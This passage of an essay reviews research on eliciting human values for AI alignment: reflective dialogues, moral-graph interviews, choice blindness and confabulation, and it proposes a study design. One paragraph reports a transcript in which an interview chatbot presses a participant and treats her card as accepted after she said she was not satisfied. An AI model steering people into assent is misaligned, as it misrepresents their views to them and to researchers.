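3. A language model guesses which features the person relied on and suggests others to consider, such as whether the agent picks up garbage. The person responds, and can go back and revise their first answers.
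4. The model estimates how likely the person is to call each of a new set of games respectful, and asks about the one it is least sure of.
5. Using the whole conversation, the model judges further games on the person's behalf.

In step 4, the model's uncertainty is 1 minus the difference between its two probabilities. A game with a 52% chance of "respectful" and a 48% chance of "disrespectful" scores 0.96, so the program would ask about it before a game with chances of 90% and 10%, which scores 0.20.

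After the dialogue, participants labelled 50 games themselves, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the model. In a second study, nine people did the same with dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to hit.

| Method | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
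| Small neural network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The scores for respect average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful games, so guessing would score 50%. Participants disagreed a lot about respect. One considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, three others used seven criteria each, and only one pair used the same set. The pooled network was therefore useless, and the dialogue did best. Participants agreed more about the car dilemmas, where the pooled network beat the dialogue by 12 points. Questioning people individually seems more worthwhile on subjects where they differ.

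The dialogue needed only a few examples, but it didn't save time. It took 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second, while participants could label 30 examples in about eight minutes. For the car dilemmas, labelling was quicker and more accurate. The language models were early ones, and newer models might learn more from the same conversation.

It is also unclear why reflection helped. The version without reflection used only what people had written before they saw the program's guesses, according to *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the same studies. But people labelled the test games after the whole dialogue, and several said the program's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. If someone came to care about garbage only because the program mentioned it, the full version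 would predict their labels better without having learned anything about their original view. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because only one of the nine people in the second study went back to revise their first answers, and the dialogue still helped. The researchers could have checked by also having people label some games before the dialogue.

### Interviews about past choices

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used interviews to collect values from many people, aiming to train a model on the results. They define a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and that isn't merely a means to something else. When someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it is open is only a practical requirement, but whether they can talk intimately there reflects something they care about.

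The researchers recruited 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three contentious questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, including one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The process then had four steps:

1. A chatbot asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the person answers with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks about a similar choice in their own life, or about someone they admire, and what they or that person paid attention to.
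2. The model turns the answers into a "values card", which has a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. The person can ask for changes.
3. The person reads three stories, written by a model, in which a character moves from one value to another. They say whether the character became wiser.
4. Where most people agree that the character did, the program draws an arrow from the first value to the second. Klingefjord and colleagues call the resulting network a moral graph. Theirs had 85 values and 100 arrows.

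97% of participants got as far as a values card, and 89.1% felt the process represented them well. The first step could help a system that has someone's diary, because the diary would contain real choices to ask about.

The approval figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Before showing someone a new card, the program looked for an existing one that expressed the same value. If it found one, it showed them that card, which it had written after interviewing somebody else. When the researchers later asked people about these merged cards, 95% said the card represented them well. Either the program was very good at matching people or they would have accepted any sensible card on the subject. Showing some people a random card would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Klingefjord and colleagues don't report doing so.

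The chatbot could also be persistent. In one published transcript, it writes a card instructing ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objects that this should apply only to Christians. The chatbot asks whether she is satisfied with the card, and she says no. It then asks whether the card reflects what she would want in her own ChatGPT conversations. She says yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanks her for submitting her value.

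### How much is a yes worth?

People may also agree with a false account of themselves when nobody is pressing them. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those they later claimed to have noticed. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness". People explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence and detail as their real ones, and sometimes cited a feature that only the rejected face had.

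Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, got similar results with moral opinions, which may matter more to people than the choice of a face. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements and asked people to explain their answers. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. They were no more likely to notice reversals of general principles than of opinions on current issues. They noticed more often when they had expressed a strong opinion, but even among the most extreme ratings, they missed 31% of the reversals.

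The false answers can last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, reversed two political answers for each of 140 people, who accepted 52% of the reversals. When people answered again a week later, 41% of their answers to questions with an accepted reversal were still on the opposite side from their original view, compared with 12% for unaltered questions. People probably accepted reversals more often where their views were weak, so a fairer comparison also includes the reversals they corrected. This lowers the 41% to about 26%, still about twice the rate for unaltered questions.

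The change was larger when people had to give reasons for the false answer, and a second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings. So if a system reaches a wrong conclusion about Ines and asks her to explain it, she may come to believe it.

The effect varies. Strandberg and colleagues report that swapping photographs of faces had no effect on people's preferences a week later in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014). In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, people were less confident about reversed answers even when they hadn't noticed the reversal. A system could therefore ask Ines how sure she is and give less weight to a hesitant yes.

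Her explanations may be unreliable even without any trickery. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe why they did something, and offer a plausible theory instead. In one of their studies, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them. If Ines says she wrote an entry to let off steam, she may be remembering that evening, or she may be giving the reason anyone would give. A system could show the entry to strangers and ask them to guess her reason. If they guess the same one, she may still be right, but the system has learned little from her answer.

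People accept vague descriptions of themselves especially easily. In a study published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, taken largely from an astrology book, and told each one it was based on a test they had taken. On average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

A system can allow for this by estimating how often people agree with false statements about themselves. In the example of the ten entries, suppose the system tells the writer that her career seems to matter most to her. If 95% of people would agree when this is true and 75% when it is false, her saying yes raises the probability that it is true only from 0.70 to 0.75, while her saying no lowers it to 0.32. The system would learn much more from her corrections than from her agreement.

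It could estimate these rates for Ines by including some statements based on a stranger's diary. If she accepted 90% of the statements based on her own diary and 60% of the others, she would be only 1.5 times as likely to say yes to a statement based on her own diary. She should know in advance that some statements will be about someone else, and find out soon afterwards which they were, so that she doesn't come to believe them.

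### Suggestion or discovery?

An AI's description of a person's values could influence that person in the same way. This may have happened to the doctoral student who began to agree with a chatbot's low estimate of his concern for national security. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this by randomly assigning people accurate or altered AI portraits and then asking them to describe their own values. The closest evidence comes from false feedback about survey answers. In *Depolarizing American voters*, such feedback made people see themselves, at least momentarily, as more open to competing candidates.

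An AI portrait might influence people less than this, because they know it is a guess, whereas the people in these experiments thought they were looking at their own answers. It might also influence them more, because it can include quotations from their diary and a fluent explanation.

But a change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake. Blair and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when they meet an unfamiliar situation. Someone who had never thought about garbage might be glad that the program mentioned it. Researchers could test whether the program helps people think or supplies their answers by mentioning garbage first to half of the participants and time spent in other agents' orchards first to the rest, then letting everyone consider both. The program probably helped people think if the two groups reached similar definitions of respect, and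 probably supplied the answer if each group kept to the idea it heard first.

Until someone does this, a system can at least ask before it suggests anything. It could ask Ines "What do you make of that?" rather than "What got in the way?", which implies that she wanted to paint more than she did. The first question also lets her say that she is content with her evenings. The system could wait until she has answered to show her its own explanation alongside a different one, much as the program for planning medical treatment held back its recommendation until people had chosen.

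### A study that could settle the question

To find out how much a record reveals about someone's values, researchers need to know what the person thinks on reflection, without the system having influenced it. They could do this as follows:

1. Collect diaries, chats or logs that 200 people produced before they heard of the study.
2. Have the system predict each person's judgments on 40 yes-or-no dilemmas, and store the predictions where neither the participants nor the interviewers can see them.
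3. A few weeks later, give each person the relevant facts and the best arguments on both sides of each dilemma. Let them think for several days before they answer.
4. Repeat this a month later with different interviewers, to see how stable the judgments are and whether they depend on who is asking.
5. Compare the system's accuracy with that of the same model given only the person's age, sex and background, given only their answers to a short values questionnaire, and given a stranger's record.

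The researchers should also report the results separately for people whose judgments are unusual for their group. They should not show anyone a portrait until after the second round. They could then give half of the participants accurate portraits and the rest altered ones, and test whether the portraits change the participants' answers.

Repeating the judgments shows how accurate a perfect system could be. Suppose each answer has a 92% chance of matching the person's settled view, independently of the other. The two rounds will then agree 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85), but a system that knew everyone's settled views would match 92% of the answers, so accuracy can exceed the agreement between rounds. A stable answer may still not be the person's own, since some of Strandberg and colleagues' false answers lasted a week. For that reason, nobody should see the system's output before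 the second round.

Suppose the model is right 65% of the time with background facts alone, 72% when it also has the questionnaire, 74% when it has the record instead, and 77% with both. The record would close a third of the gap between 65% and 92%, but an eight-minute questionnaire would close about a quarter of it. The five points that the record adds to the questionnaire would be a better measure of the record's value. If that gain varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, its standard error would be 2.2 points with 20 participants and 0.7 with 200, so a small study could easily fail to detect it.

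No published study seems to have all these controls. Blair and colleagues compared their program with a pooled model, but they collected people's judgments only once, after the program had made its suggestions. Klingefjord and colleagues asked people about cards they had already seen. Yun and colleagues treated the questionnaire as the correct answer, though it could have been a rival predictor, and they reported no population baseline. Park and colleagues had the best scoring method, with both a retest and a demographic baseline. But they built their digital twins from interviews conducted for the study, and tested them on quick survey answers rather than judgments that people had taken days to consider.
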